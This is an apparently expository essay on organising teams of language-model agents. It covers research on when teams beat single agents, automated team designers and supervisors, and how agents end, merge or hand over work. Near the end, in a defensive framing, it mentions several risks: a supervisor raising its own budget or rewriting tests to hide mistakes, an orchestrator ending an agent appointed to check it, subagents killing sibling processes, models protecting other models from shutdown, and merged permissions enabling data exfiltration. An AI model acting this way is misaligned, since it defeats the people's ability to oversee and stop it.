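Choosing a structure before the work starts requires a prediction of how well it will do. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how far such predictions are possible. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using a single agent and four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
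- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs subagents that have no contact with one another.
- In a decentralised team, equals debate until they agree.
- In a hybrid team, an orchestrator directs subagents that can also exchange messages.

Every arrangement had the same total token budget, so the members of a team had to share the tokens a single agent could use alone. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower the teams' rates were, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

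| Task | One agent | Best reported change | Worst reported change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
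| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%, so a developer who always used a team would have gained nothing overall. The financial tasks are easy to divide. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the material and crafts the object in three steps. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its tokens on messages.

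Each step in the Minecraft tasks depends on the one before, which distinguishes them from the financial tasks. The two are about equally difficult, scoring 0.42 and 0.41 on the researchers' complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

A single agent's success rate also helps indicate whether a team will do better. When that rate was already above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. This held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repairs and command-line tasks, though each combination had only 20 tasks. Office work was an exception, where the decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. Even so, the link between high single-agent success and worse team results was the only pattern in the study that remained clear under both of the stricter statistical checks.

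Kim and colleagues used such features to build a formula that picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-back configurations. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and a formula that used only the model's general ability was right 54% of the time. But the held-back configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to build the formula, and it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of that data entirely.

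Ou's claim that nobody can predict which structure will work is therefore too strong for familiar kinds of work, although it may hold for new ones. Making the prediction requires first running a single agent on similar tasks to see how well it does. The experimenters chose every structure themselves, so the study doesn't show whether agents or outsiders would make better use of those single-agent results.

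### A score calculated before the work starts

The simplest outside chooser is a formula. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe software for small language models that scores each request from 0 to 10:

$$C = 0.15\,f_{\text{length}} + 0.25\,f_{\text{requirements}} + 0.20\,f_{\text{subjects}} + 0.20\,f_{\text{tools}} + 0.20\,f_{\text{reasoning}}$$

If the score is below a threshold, one agent does the task. Otherwise, the software splits the task into parts, which run in parallel if they are independent and in sequence if not. Higher scores can lead to more elaborate arrangements.

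All five factors come from the wording of the request. The software counts words, and it treats questions, conjunctions, numbered items and semicolons as signs of separate requirements, worth two points each. It uses keywords to identify the subjects and tools involved. A verb such as "list" counts as simple reasoning and earns 3 points, while "compare" earns 7 and "design" earns 9.

Two made-up requests show the formula's main weakness. The first, "Compare the deadlines for reporting a data leak in twenty countries' data-protection laws", probably matches only the legal keywords. The second is a chatty 60-word request to design a party invitation, with five separate requirements and keywords from two subjects.

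| Factor | Weight | Twenty laws | Party invitation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Length | 0.15 | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements | 0.25 | 0 | 10 |
| Subjects | 0.20 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Tools | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 0.20 | 7 | 9 |
| Score | | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The laws total 600,000 tokens, but the formula doesn't include their length. Even the highest possible tool score would raise that request only to 4.2, so the invitation would still be more likely to get a team.

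Another problem is that the software decides to split a task before it considers whether the parts depend on one another. It then uses the answer to choose between parallel and sequential work. But for tasks like the ones in Minecraft, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that dependence between steps is a reason not to split at all.

Even so, this crude score seems to help. Srivastava and colleagues report that routing tasks by score improved results by 3.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and by 7.9% for one with 32 billion. It also reduced wasted computation by 23% on tasks that would otherwise have gone to the wrong arrangement, they report. These figures estimate what the router adds to EffGen, but they don't show whether it chooses better than the same model would if it decided for itself when to split a task.

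A formula has practical advantages that don't depend on its accuracy. It takes almost no compute to run, and a person can work out the result beforehand. Agents can't get a larger team by arguing for one, although a user could get one by adding semicolons.

### An optimiser with a budget

*BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's budget. Before the work begins, the system chooses which models to use and how to connect them.

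For the models, it uses integer programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of whole items within a limit. The method values one strong model above any number of cheap ones that the budget could buy. With a budget *B* and two models to choose from, a cheap model that costs *c* has a value of 1, and the strong model has a value of

$$w = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{B}{c} \right\rfloor$$

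where the brackets mean rounding down. The program then picks at least two agents with the highest total value that the budget allows.

The experiments used DeepSeek-V3 as the strong model and GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap one. At the paper's prices, a call with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost $0.000685 with DeepSeek-V3 and $0.000250 with GPT-4.1 nano.

| Budget (millionths of a dollar) | Value of a strong model | Team chosen | Estimated cost |
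| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 500 | 3 | 2 cheap | 500 |
| 1,250 | 6 | 1 strong, 2 cheap | 1,185 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 2 strong, 2 cheap | 1,870 |

The size of this team depends on the budget. The cost estimates are the same for every problem in a benchmark, so easy and hard problems get the same models.

Only the connections depend on the individual problem. A small trained program picks one of four topologies from the problem and the budget: a line, a star, a feedback loop in which a critic checks the work, or a planner that directs the other agents as it goes. Yang and colleagues trained the program on recorded runs. They rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for unspent money, and heavily penalised exceeding the budget. The program mostly chose lines and stars when money was tight. With more money, it favoured feedback loops for mathematics and lines for programming.

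It never chose the planner, the only one of the four that lets an agent decide the next step during the work. The researchers attribute this to planners costing more and to the risk that one bad plan ruins a whole run. But the tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics and short Python programs. Such tasks rarely produce the surprises that Lu's argument for agent choice depends on. The same training might have favoured the planner on long research jobs.

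The paper's headline result is a saving of up to 86% compared with well-known agent software. The saving is smaller in a simpler comparison in the same paper, which uses two DeepSeek-V3 agents in a line. Costs are in millionths of a dollar per task.

| System | School mathematics | Cost | Python programs | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Most accurate existing software | 95.4% | 1,425 | 82.2% | 3,735 |
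| Two strong agents in a line | 95.1% | 616 | 80.8% | 1,037 |
| BAMAS | 95.3% | 543 | 82.6% | 529 |

Compared with the simple pair, BAMAS saved 12% on mathematics and about half on programming, with nearly the same or slightly better accuracy. Much of the 86% therefore comes from avoiding expensive software. The pair differs from BAMAS in both its models and its topology, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the rest of the saving. Every system in the table used at least two agents, so it is unclear whether one would have been enough.

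The budget worked as a target, and runs rarely went over it. In the worst case, on competition mathematics, 30 of 1,000 tasks exceeded the budget. A user who can't accept any overrun would still need a hard limit in the harness.

### A designer trained on results

A formula or an optimiser that chooses only once can't respond if its choice fails. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentConductor*, trained a small language model to design teams for programming-contest problems and to redesign them after a failure:

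1. The designer judges whether the problem is easy, medium or hard.
2. It writes a plan that lists which agents act at each stage and which earlier results each one receives. The agents come from a fixed set of roles, such as planner, coder and tester.
3. The agents, which run on GPT-4o mini, carry out the plan, and the tester runs their program.
4. If the program fails, the designer receives the error report and writes a new plan. It has two attempts in total.

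The designer first learned to imitate 4,500 example plans. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for plans that the software could execute, programs that passed their tests, and teams with few agents, connections and sequential stages. It lost reward if it used more than four agents on an easy problem, seven on a medium one or ten on a hard one. The designer is a supervisor because it doesn't write any of the program itself, whereas Kimi's orchestrator could also use tools.

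| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini alone | Best rival | AgentConductor |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| APPS | 20.3% | 51.3% (MetaGPT) | 58.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 44.9% (Chain-of-Agents) | 46.3% |
| CodeContests | 18.6% | 37.7% (FlowReasoner) | 38.8% |

The paper claims a lead of up to 14.6 percentage points, but the largest lead in its own results is 7.5. The best rival on APPS was MetaGPT, a fixed team that people designed. It beat every rival automatic method on that benchmark, which suggests that choosing the structure automatically does not guarantee a good choice.

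AgentConductor also used at least 22% fewer tokens on APPS than each of the seven automatic methods whose token counts Wang and colleagues report. They give no token count for MetaGPT.

Reinforcement learning raised the designer's success rate on APPS from 29.8% to 58.8%, but much of that gain may have come from learning to write usable plans, and less from learning to pick better teams. Before the training, only 56.5% of its plans met the rules on format and team size. If all the invalid plans failed, the valid ones succeeded about 53% of the time, not far below the final rate.

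The second attempt may also explain part of the lead, because an agent that has read an error report might fix its program without any change to the team. The experiments removed stages of training and parts of the reward, but none gave the original team a second attempt.

The skill also didn't carry over well to other work. Given new roles but no further training, the system succeeded 15.8% of the time on 50 general research questions. After retraining for such tasks, it reached 53.8% on a selection from the same benchmark. A company would need suitable training data for each kind of work, as it would to train budget estimates like those of Lin and colleagues.

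*DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same team of agents and changes only who communicates with whom. A manager agent sets a goal for each round. Every other agent then writes a short description of what it needs and what it can offer, and software opens a private channel wherever a need matches an offer. On programming and mathematics tests, DyTopo scored 6.2 higher on average than the strongest alternative.

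In the twenty-laws example, the subagent reading Belgian law might ask for a definition that the one reading French law could offer. Each subagent would report its own needs, which no other agent can see, but wouldn't have to identify which other subagent could help. The method still depends on agents identifying what they need.

### A supervisor that redesigns the team

In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) give the chooser much more freedom. Their supervisor is an agent that can invent roles, decide how agents work together and specify what they must write down for their successors. When a team finishes its run or a timer goes off, the supervisor examines the team's progress, looks for the reason the team got stuck, and designs the next one. All the teams share files containing earlier programs, findings, failed attempts and the supervisor's notes.

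The main test was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, for one step in running the DeepSeek-V3 language model. The researchers compared its speed with that of a kernel written by experts. With equal token budgets, the evolving team's kernel reached 0.74 times the speed of the experts' kernel, while one written by a single agent on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.51 times. With more money, the team's kernel reached 1.21 times the experts' speed and was faster on 36 of 47 workloads.

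The single agent gave up on the best design, which required a difficult set of instructions for multiplying matrices. After repeated failures with those instructions, it switched to easier ones and spent the rest of its budget refining a design that could never be very fast.

The supervisor noticed the same habit in its first team, a single agent. It added a second agent, called the Disciplinarian, to block any change that abandoned the difficult instructions. The next kernel was the first correct one to use them, but it ran at 0.065 times the experts' speed, down from 0.15. A rule that favoured the higher-scoring team would have gone back to the easy design. The supervisor accepted the lower speed, and later teams built on the slower kernel.

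The fifth version of the team had permission to spawn a partner but never used it. The supervisor concluded that it should divide the work itself. It assigned one agent to a fault that was hard to fix and barred it from the main program, and told another to improve the main program and leave the fault alone. The first agent found that its approach would not work, while the second raised the speed from 0.34 to 0.49.

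The supervisor could also shrink a team. In a later project to run a large model on a Mac, it expanded the team from one agent to three, then cut it to two, and it reassigned the agents' roles six times.

The 0.74 and 0.51 are each the better of two runs, too few to measure how much luck contributed. In a separate test with an $800 budget, the evolving team scored 0.72 and 0.69 in its two runs, which is somewhat reassuring. Two systems built specifically for writing kernels scored no higher than 0.60 and 0.45.

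The comparison with a fixed team is harder to trust. A team of four with permanent roles reached 0.55 times the experts' speed according to the paper's introduction, but 0.31 according to the section on that experiment. That section also says both teams used the same model, but the set-up description lists Opus 4.7 for the fixed team and Opus 4.6 for the evolving one. The researchers ran the fixed team only once. A comparison with OpenAI's Codex, which reached 0.28, involved a different company's model.

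The paper explains why the fixed team was slow. One agent knew how the chip needed data arranged in memory, but another had written code that arranged it differently. They exchanged messages about the numbers involved and agreed, but nobody read the code to check. A single agent with both pieces of information would probably have spotted the error.

Later tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, are better controlled but involve only one run each. On a kernel for an AMD chip, with $300 each, the evolving team made the starting program 2.13 times as fast and a single agent made it 1.65 times as fast. On the Mac project, which started from an already optimised program, the gains at $200 were 5.6% for the team and 4.7% for the single agent. The team reached 8.3% after spending a total of $509. Its clearest advantage on that project was being able to make use of more money before the deadline.

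### What else differed in these comparisons?

None of these studies changes only who chooses the structure and keeps everything else the same, so we can't tell from them whether choosing it from outside gives better results.

| Comparison | Who chose on the other side | What else differed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| BAMAS and two strong agents in a line | People, in advance | The choice of models |
| AgentConductor and MetaGPT | People, in advance | A redesigned team for the second attempt |
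| Evolving team and single agent | The single agent | The number of agents and the shared records |
| Evolving team and fixed team | People, in advance | Possibly the model |
| The five arrangements in the scaling study | The experimenters on both sides | Only the structure |

The comparison between the evolving team and the single agent comes closest to answering this question, because both used the same model and spent the same amount of money. But the paper doesn't state whether the single agent could start subagents. If it could, it chose its own structure and did worse than a team with a supervisor. If it couldn't, the result shows only that a well-run team can beat one agent.

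The unused permission to spawn a partner is more direct evidence, since the agents could have spawned one themselves and the supervisor then did it for them. But this happened in one version of one team. The sixth version also inherited everything the fifth had learned, so it might have made part of its gain without a new structure. An agent's failure to use a tool may also reflect its instructions. The small model that Lan and colleagues tested never delegated until they trained it, and then it delegated constantly.

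A fair test would give a working agent the same records, pauses for review and power to redesign the team that the supervisor has. If the working agent still did worse, the cause would have to be its involvement in the work.

### Can a supervisor share the agents' faults?

If language models judge their own work too poorly to choose their own structure, it seems odd to let another language model choose it. That supervisor may need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

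The objection matters most if the working agent and the supervisor make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 30% of the occasions when the team needs to change. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss the same occasion only 9% of the time. If they always miss the same occasions, that figure is 30%, and the supervisor adds expense without catching anything the agent missed. Kaddour and colleagues found that a second agent running on the same model was also far too optimistic about the first agent's chances, which is good reason to expect some overlap.

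The supervisor in Cao and colleagues' system is itself a Claude Code agent, and it also missed things. In its final report, the fourth version of the team recommended a way past the main obstacle. The next three teams didn't use the advice because it wasn't in the notes they all read, and the supervisor didn't pass it on when it designed those teams. The supervisor eventually noticed this, added an agent to combine earlier findings, and made that agent's summary required reading. The recommended method then worked in a test for the first time.

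A supervisor has two advantages even if it is no more capable than the workers. It hasn't spent hours on one approach, so its context isn't full of reasons to continue with it. It can also compare several teams, while each worker knows mainly about its own attempt. The same kernel fault made three teams in a row fail, and that pattern was easier to see in the records of all three than from inside any one team.

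The designer doesn't have to be a stronger model, either. AgentConductor's designer has only 3 billion parameters. In web research tests by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents did better than the reverse for all three companies' models.

But in the kernel project, tests showed whether each program was correct and a timer showed how fast it ran, so the supervisor didn't have to rely on anyone's report. Many tasks lack such checks. Unless it opened the sources itself, a supervisor for the twenty laws would depend on the subagents' word that they had read the official texts, nearly as much as the orchestrator does. The case for a supervisor is therefore strongest where something other than a language model measures the results.

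The scoring rule and the optimiser avoid the simple form of the regress because neither is a language model, but they have other faults. A formula has no attachment to its plan, yet it also can't detect that the twenty laws are long. People chose its factors and weights, so it misses whatever they failed to consider.

Limiting the supervisor's power also ends the regress of supervisors approving supervisors. If a supervisor with a fixed budget picks the wrong team, it wastes part of that budget and can correct the mistake at the next review. It doesn't need a second supervisor to approve each design, provided it can't raise its own budget or rewrite the tests, powers it could use to hide its mistakes.

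## Who should end or merge agents?

Creating an unnecessary agent wastes money, but ending the wrong one can destroy work that no other agent has. Merging carries the same risk, because at least one of the original agents disappears. The damage depends mainly on what the harness saves. A person or another agent can usually resume the work if the harness keeps the agent's full record, but if it keeps only files and final reports, anything the agent hadn't written down is lost.

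### How agents end

| How the agent ends | Who or what decides | What usually remains | What can go wrong |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| It finishes | The agent | A final report and saved files | The agent may wrongly believe it has succeeded |
| Its parent stops it | The parent | Saved files, and a partial report if the parent asks for one | The parent may not know about an unreported finding |
| It reaches a limit | The harness or the operating system | Files saved so far | The agent may stop halfway through a change |
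| Its parent ends first | Nobody, unless the harness has a rule | Saved files, and perhaps a report that nobody receives | The agent may keep spending money on work nobody will use |

System designers can easily overlook the last case. Suppose the orchestrator comparing the twenty laws crashes while its four subagents are still reading. The harness could end all four and lose their unfinished work, or let them finish within their existing budgets and save their reports for a new orchestrator. Letting them finish is better for reading laws, but riskier if the subagents are sending e-mails that only the old orchestrator was tracking.

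### Agents as operating-system processes

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent as a process, which is a running program managed by the operating system. The process holds the agent's conversation and sends it to a language model, usually running on another company's computers. Ending the agent ends this process but doesn't affect the model.

The model has a tool for shell commands and three tools named after Unix operations. With *fork*, it starts a child with its own assignment. With *exec*, it restarts itself with an empty context window, by default on the same assignment. With *exit*, it ends and gives its parent a status number, where 0 means success and 1 to 255 mean failure. Each operation preserves different things:

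| Operation | Context window | Environment variables | Files |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| *fork* | The child has its own | The child gets a copy | Shared by default |
| *exec* | Erased | Kept | Kept |
| *exit* | Erased | Erased | Kept |

An agent whose context window is nearly full can save short notes in its environment variables, or longer ones in files, and call *exec* to restart. Ke tried this on tasks such as finding the sixth short essay about distance in a long conversation. Conversations of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens needed no restarts, while one of 178,000 tokens needed nine. The agents succeeded on all eight samples, whereas loading the whole text at once failed on five. Ke presents this as a demonstration that the method works, not a benchmark, and some of the benefit may come from reading the text in pieces.

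Restarting this way is less risky than most endings because the agent keeps its assignment, its parent and its notes. But the agent still decides when to restart and what to write down, so it can lose an important detail without noticing.

The exit status has a similar weakness. The model sets the number, so a 0 means only that the agent reported success. If a script starts the next agent whenever the previous one returns 0, an overconfident agent can pass on bad work. By contrast, when the operating system kills an agent for exceeding a limit, the system itself records the cause. However, an agent killed abruptly may have no chance to leave an error message, which could help its parent decide whether to retry, skip the job or ask for help.

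Ke lists child processes among the resources that an exiting agent releases if it doesn't wait for them. However, Unix doesn't end a process just because its parent has exited. The agent software would have to end the child processes itself, or orphaned agents could keep calling their models and running up costs.

Another problem is that when an agent exits, it loses what it learned, but the changes it made remain. If an agent exits halfway through editing ten files, the partial edits are still there, but its reasons for making them are gone. Ke argues that agents often need to undo the edits while keeping the lessons from the failed attempt. Ordinary Unix processes don't provide a way to do this.

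### Nobody seems to have trained models when to stop

Zhang divides organising agents into five decisions: when to create them, whom to give work to, how they communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. Stopping is the decision for which Zhang's survey of work up to 4 May 2026 found no explicit reinforcement-learning method. The survey is selective, so such a method may exist elsewhere. Moonshot trained Kimi's orchestrator on results under a step limit, and an orchestrator trained this way may also learn something about stopping without a separate reward for it.

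Stopping is hard to train because the right decision depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a subagent has spent $8 on a result worth $10. The choices are now:

| Choice | Further cost | Chance of success | Average gain from here |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Let it continue | $2 | 40% | $2 |
| Replace it with a new agent that has good notes | $4 | 70% | $3 |
| Replace it with a new agent that has no notes | $6 | 70% | $1 |
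| Give up | $0 | 0% | $0 |

The $8 can't be recovered, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Replacing the subagent is the best choice if there are good notes, but letting it continue is better if there are none. An ordinary training run shows the result of only one choice. To compare them all, researchers would have to save the state of the work at that point and continue from it many times with each choice.

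For now, a fixed rule such as Lin and colleagues', which is to stop at the first "impossible", can limit waste, but it doesn't show whether a replacement would do better.

### What would a real merger involve?

Suppose the orchestrator merges two of the subagents reading the twenty laws. Together they have 300,000 tokens of law in their context windows, but the merged agent's window holds only 200,000, so someone or something has to decide what to leave out. Even if everything fitted, the merged agent would have to make sense of two plans, two sets of instructions and two histories.

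A merged agent would also have to deal with contradictions. One subagent may have noted that the deadline for reporting a leak includes weekends, and the other that it doesn't. The merged agent shouldn't choose between them by confidence, since models often give wrong answers with high confidence. It needs a record of each claim's source, so that it can choose the official text over a newspaper summary. If the sources don't resolve the conflict, it should keep both claims. Otherwise the merger hides a disagreement that the orchestrator could have seen in two separate reports. Combining reports was already the weakest skill of the orchestrators that Gao and colleagues tested, and combining whole contexts involves far more material.

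Merging agents can be dangerous when it combines their permissions. Suppose one subagent can read customer files and another can send e-mail. Neither can send the files to an outsider by itself, but a merged agent with both permissions could. Limiting a child agent to its parent's permissions wouldn't prevent this if the parent has both. Keeping only the permissions the two agents share would be safe, but here they share none, so the merged agent couldn't do either job. A better approach is to work out which permissions the remaining work requires and have whoever granted the original ones approve the new set. If the work requires both, it may be safer to keep the agents separate.

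Budgets are simpler, because the merged agent can receive what the two agents haven't spent. It should also keep the earlier of their deadlines, or agents could escape a lifetime limit by merging. The original agents' subagents need a new parent, and messages sent to either original agent need a new recipient.

### Handing over instead of merging

Many designs avoid these problems by having agents write notes for a successor and then ending them. This needs only operations that most systems already have. A careful handoff could work like this:

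1. Each old agent writes down its findings, their sources, its remaining doubts and the unfinished work.
2. The harness saves these notes along with the agent's full record, and pauses the agent.
3. A new agent starts with the notes and only the permissions it needs.
4. If something is unclear, the new agent asks one of the old agents, which the harness resumes to answer.
5. The harness ends the old agents once the new one has what it needs.

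If each of the two subagents writes 3,000 tokens of notes, the successor starts with 6,000 tokens instead of 300,000. It can reopen the laws when it needs the exact wording. A person or another agent can also check the notes before the old agents end, which is much easier than checking two full context windows. If the successor fails, the harness can resume the old agents.

The main weakness is that the notes contain only what the old agent thought was worth recording. In the kernel project by Cao and colleagues, three teams missed a useful recommendation that the shared notes left out. Keeping the full record helps, and 300,000 tokens of plain text take up only a megabyte or two. But the successor will search that record only if it knows something is missing from the notes.

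A handoff also removes whatever independence the two agents had. If both read the same law separately, the orchestrator can compare their answers, but their successor will give only one. It therefore makes sense to compare the old agents' findings before ending them.

### Earlier agents that merged when work ran low

Agents that split and merged existed long before language models. *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems* (Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser, 1990) describes agents built as production systems, programs made up of if-then rules. An overloaded agent split so that its parts could work in parallel, and agents merged when the load fell to free hardware. *Organization self-design of distributed production systems* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992) formalises what agents need to know about their possible and necessary interactions to make such changes. In the paper's simulations,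 the agents adapted to changing demands.

Later researchers applied similar ideas to other kinds of agents. In *Cloning for Intelligent Adaptive Information Agents*, Decker, Sycara and Williamson (1996) had agents clone themselves while the system was running. They studied information-gathering systems, where designers can't predict workloads or which agents will fail. In *Agent Cloning*, Shehory, Sycara and colleagues (1998) allowed agents without enough resources to clone themselves, pass on tasks, merge or die. An agent that clones itself onto another computer and then dies has in effect moved there, so cloning can replace a separate method for moving agents. Shehory and colleagues supported their case with simulations too.

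In *The Use of Organizational Self-Design to Coordinate Multiagent Systems*, Kamboj (2009) explains how agents can decide when to split or merge. An agent is overloaded when it can't finish its queued tasks by their deadlines. Waiting for a missed deadline would be too late, and a single miss may just be bad luck. Kamboj's agents therefore use three figures for each task: the shortest time in which it could succeed, the expected time, and the time that guarantees completion if nothing breaks.

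They then decide at random whether to keep the current structure, with probability

$$p = e^{-\Delta E/(kT)}$$

where Δ*E* is the amount of overload or underload, *T* is the time since the last change and *k* is a constant. The chance of a change is 1 − *p*. The table shows that chance for a moderate load problem, with Δ*E*/*k* = 10, and for one twice as large.

| Time since the last change | Moderate problem | Large problem |
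| :- | :- | :- |
| 5 | 86% | 98% |
| 20 | 39% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% |

A change is more likely when the load problem is large or the last change was recent. Kamboj reasons that agents which have just reorganised are probably still adjusting to new conditions, while a long-lasting structure shouldn't change because of a brief disturbance. Kamboj also caps *p* so that the agents don't become too slow to react.

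This rule would be risky for language-model agents, because every merger or handoff can lose information. They would probably do better with a minimum wait between changes. The thresholds for merging and splitting also need to be far enough apart. If agents merge whenever both are below 50% of capacity and split above 80%, two agents at 45% will merge into one at 90%, which will immediately split.

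In one of Kamboj's examples, a single agent becomes five by time 72, and two of the five merge at time 122. To merge, one agent sends a request to another, the system joins their task structures, and one of the two agents ends. Permissions transfer with the tasks, so the remaining agent is allowed to do everything that either was allowed to do before. However, a designer can require that certain pairs of tasks be split between different agents. Such a rule could, for example, prevent the system from merging an agent that writes code with the one that reviews it.

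### Agents can decide without judging themselves

Kamboj's agents decide for themselves when to split or merge, but they use a rule the designer chose in advance. They base their estimates on task descriptions and deadlines rather than on confidence in their own abilities. This shows that agents can make structural decisions without the self-judgement that Ou distrusts, provided they can't alter the measurements or the rule.

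So and Durfee (1993), in *An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change*, compare this local approach with central control, in which a single powerful agent monitors the organisation, designs alternatives and imposes the best one. In the local approach, each agent responds to what it can observe nearby, and one change can set off others. They study central control because the agent in charge should have the most complete information about the organisation. They describe the two approaches as extremes, with most real systems between them.

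They also calculate when a team is faster than a single agent, using the simple task of adding *N* numbers. Let τ be the time for one addition and δ the time for one message. A single agent needs *N*τ. If messages are faster than additions, a tree of agents in which each agent adds two numbers needs

$$2\delta(\log_2 N - 1) + 2\tau \log_2 N$$

With two seconds per addition and one second per message, this gives:

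| Numbers to add | Agents in the tree | Time for the tree | Time for one agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 4 | 3 | 10 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 8 | 7 | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 16 | 15 | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 64 | 63 | 34 seconds | 128 seconds |

If the jobs shrink from 64 numbers to eight, the team no longer saves time. A supervisor should then replace it with one agent, and doesn't need to ask the agents whether they are still useful.

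The calculation works because the time for each step is known, but language-model agents usually can't predict how much work is left. A harness can still measure some things without asking the agent, such as how full its context window is, how many documents are waiting and how close the deadline is. These figures can show that an agent has spare capacity, but not whether it is the only agent with an important finding.

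Merging agents is also less useful now than it was in 1990. A waiting agent that makes no calls to its model costs almost nothing, although it may count toward a cap on open agents. The stronger reason to merge language-model agents is that their work overlaps or depends on the same information. Recognizing this requires looking at the content of the work, which an orchestrator that assigned the tasks is often well placed to do. Load measurements can then confirm that the merged agent can handle the combined work.

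### Who may end another agent?

An orchestrator can usually decide when it no longer needs a subagent, because it knows how the subagent's part fits into the whole task. Before ending it, the orchestrator should ask for a final report, unless the subagent is doing harm. But an orchestrator shouldn't be able to end an agent that someone else appointed to check its work, because it could then get rid of an objection without answering it.

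Agents may also be able to end other agents without anyone intending it. Quine's shell tool can run the Unix *kill* command, even though Quine has no special tool for ending other agents. Unix normally lets a process kill any other process under the same user account. A subagent could therefore end its siblings or even its parent, unless the operator separates the agents with different accounts or sandboxes.

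The opposite problem is an agent that won't end another when it should. Some experiments have found that models act to protect other models from shutdown. An emergency stop should therefore work without the agreement of any agent, including the one being stopped. People already have such a stop in Claude Code's agent teams.

A quick stop is easier to justify if it doesn't delete anything. The harness can pause an agent, save its record and let a person or orchestrator resume it if the decision was wrong. This makes it reasonable to let several parties stop an agent, and to let a simple rule trigger a stop even if it sometimes does so wrongly. Deleting the record can't be reversed, and the record may be the only evidence of what a misbehaving agent did. It should be deleted only by people, or under a retention rule that the agents can't change.
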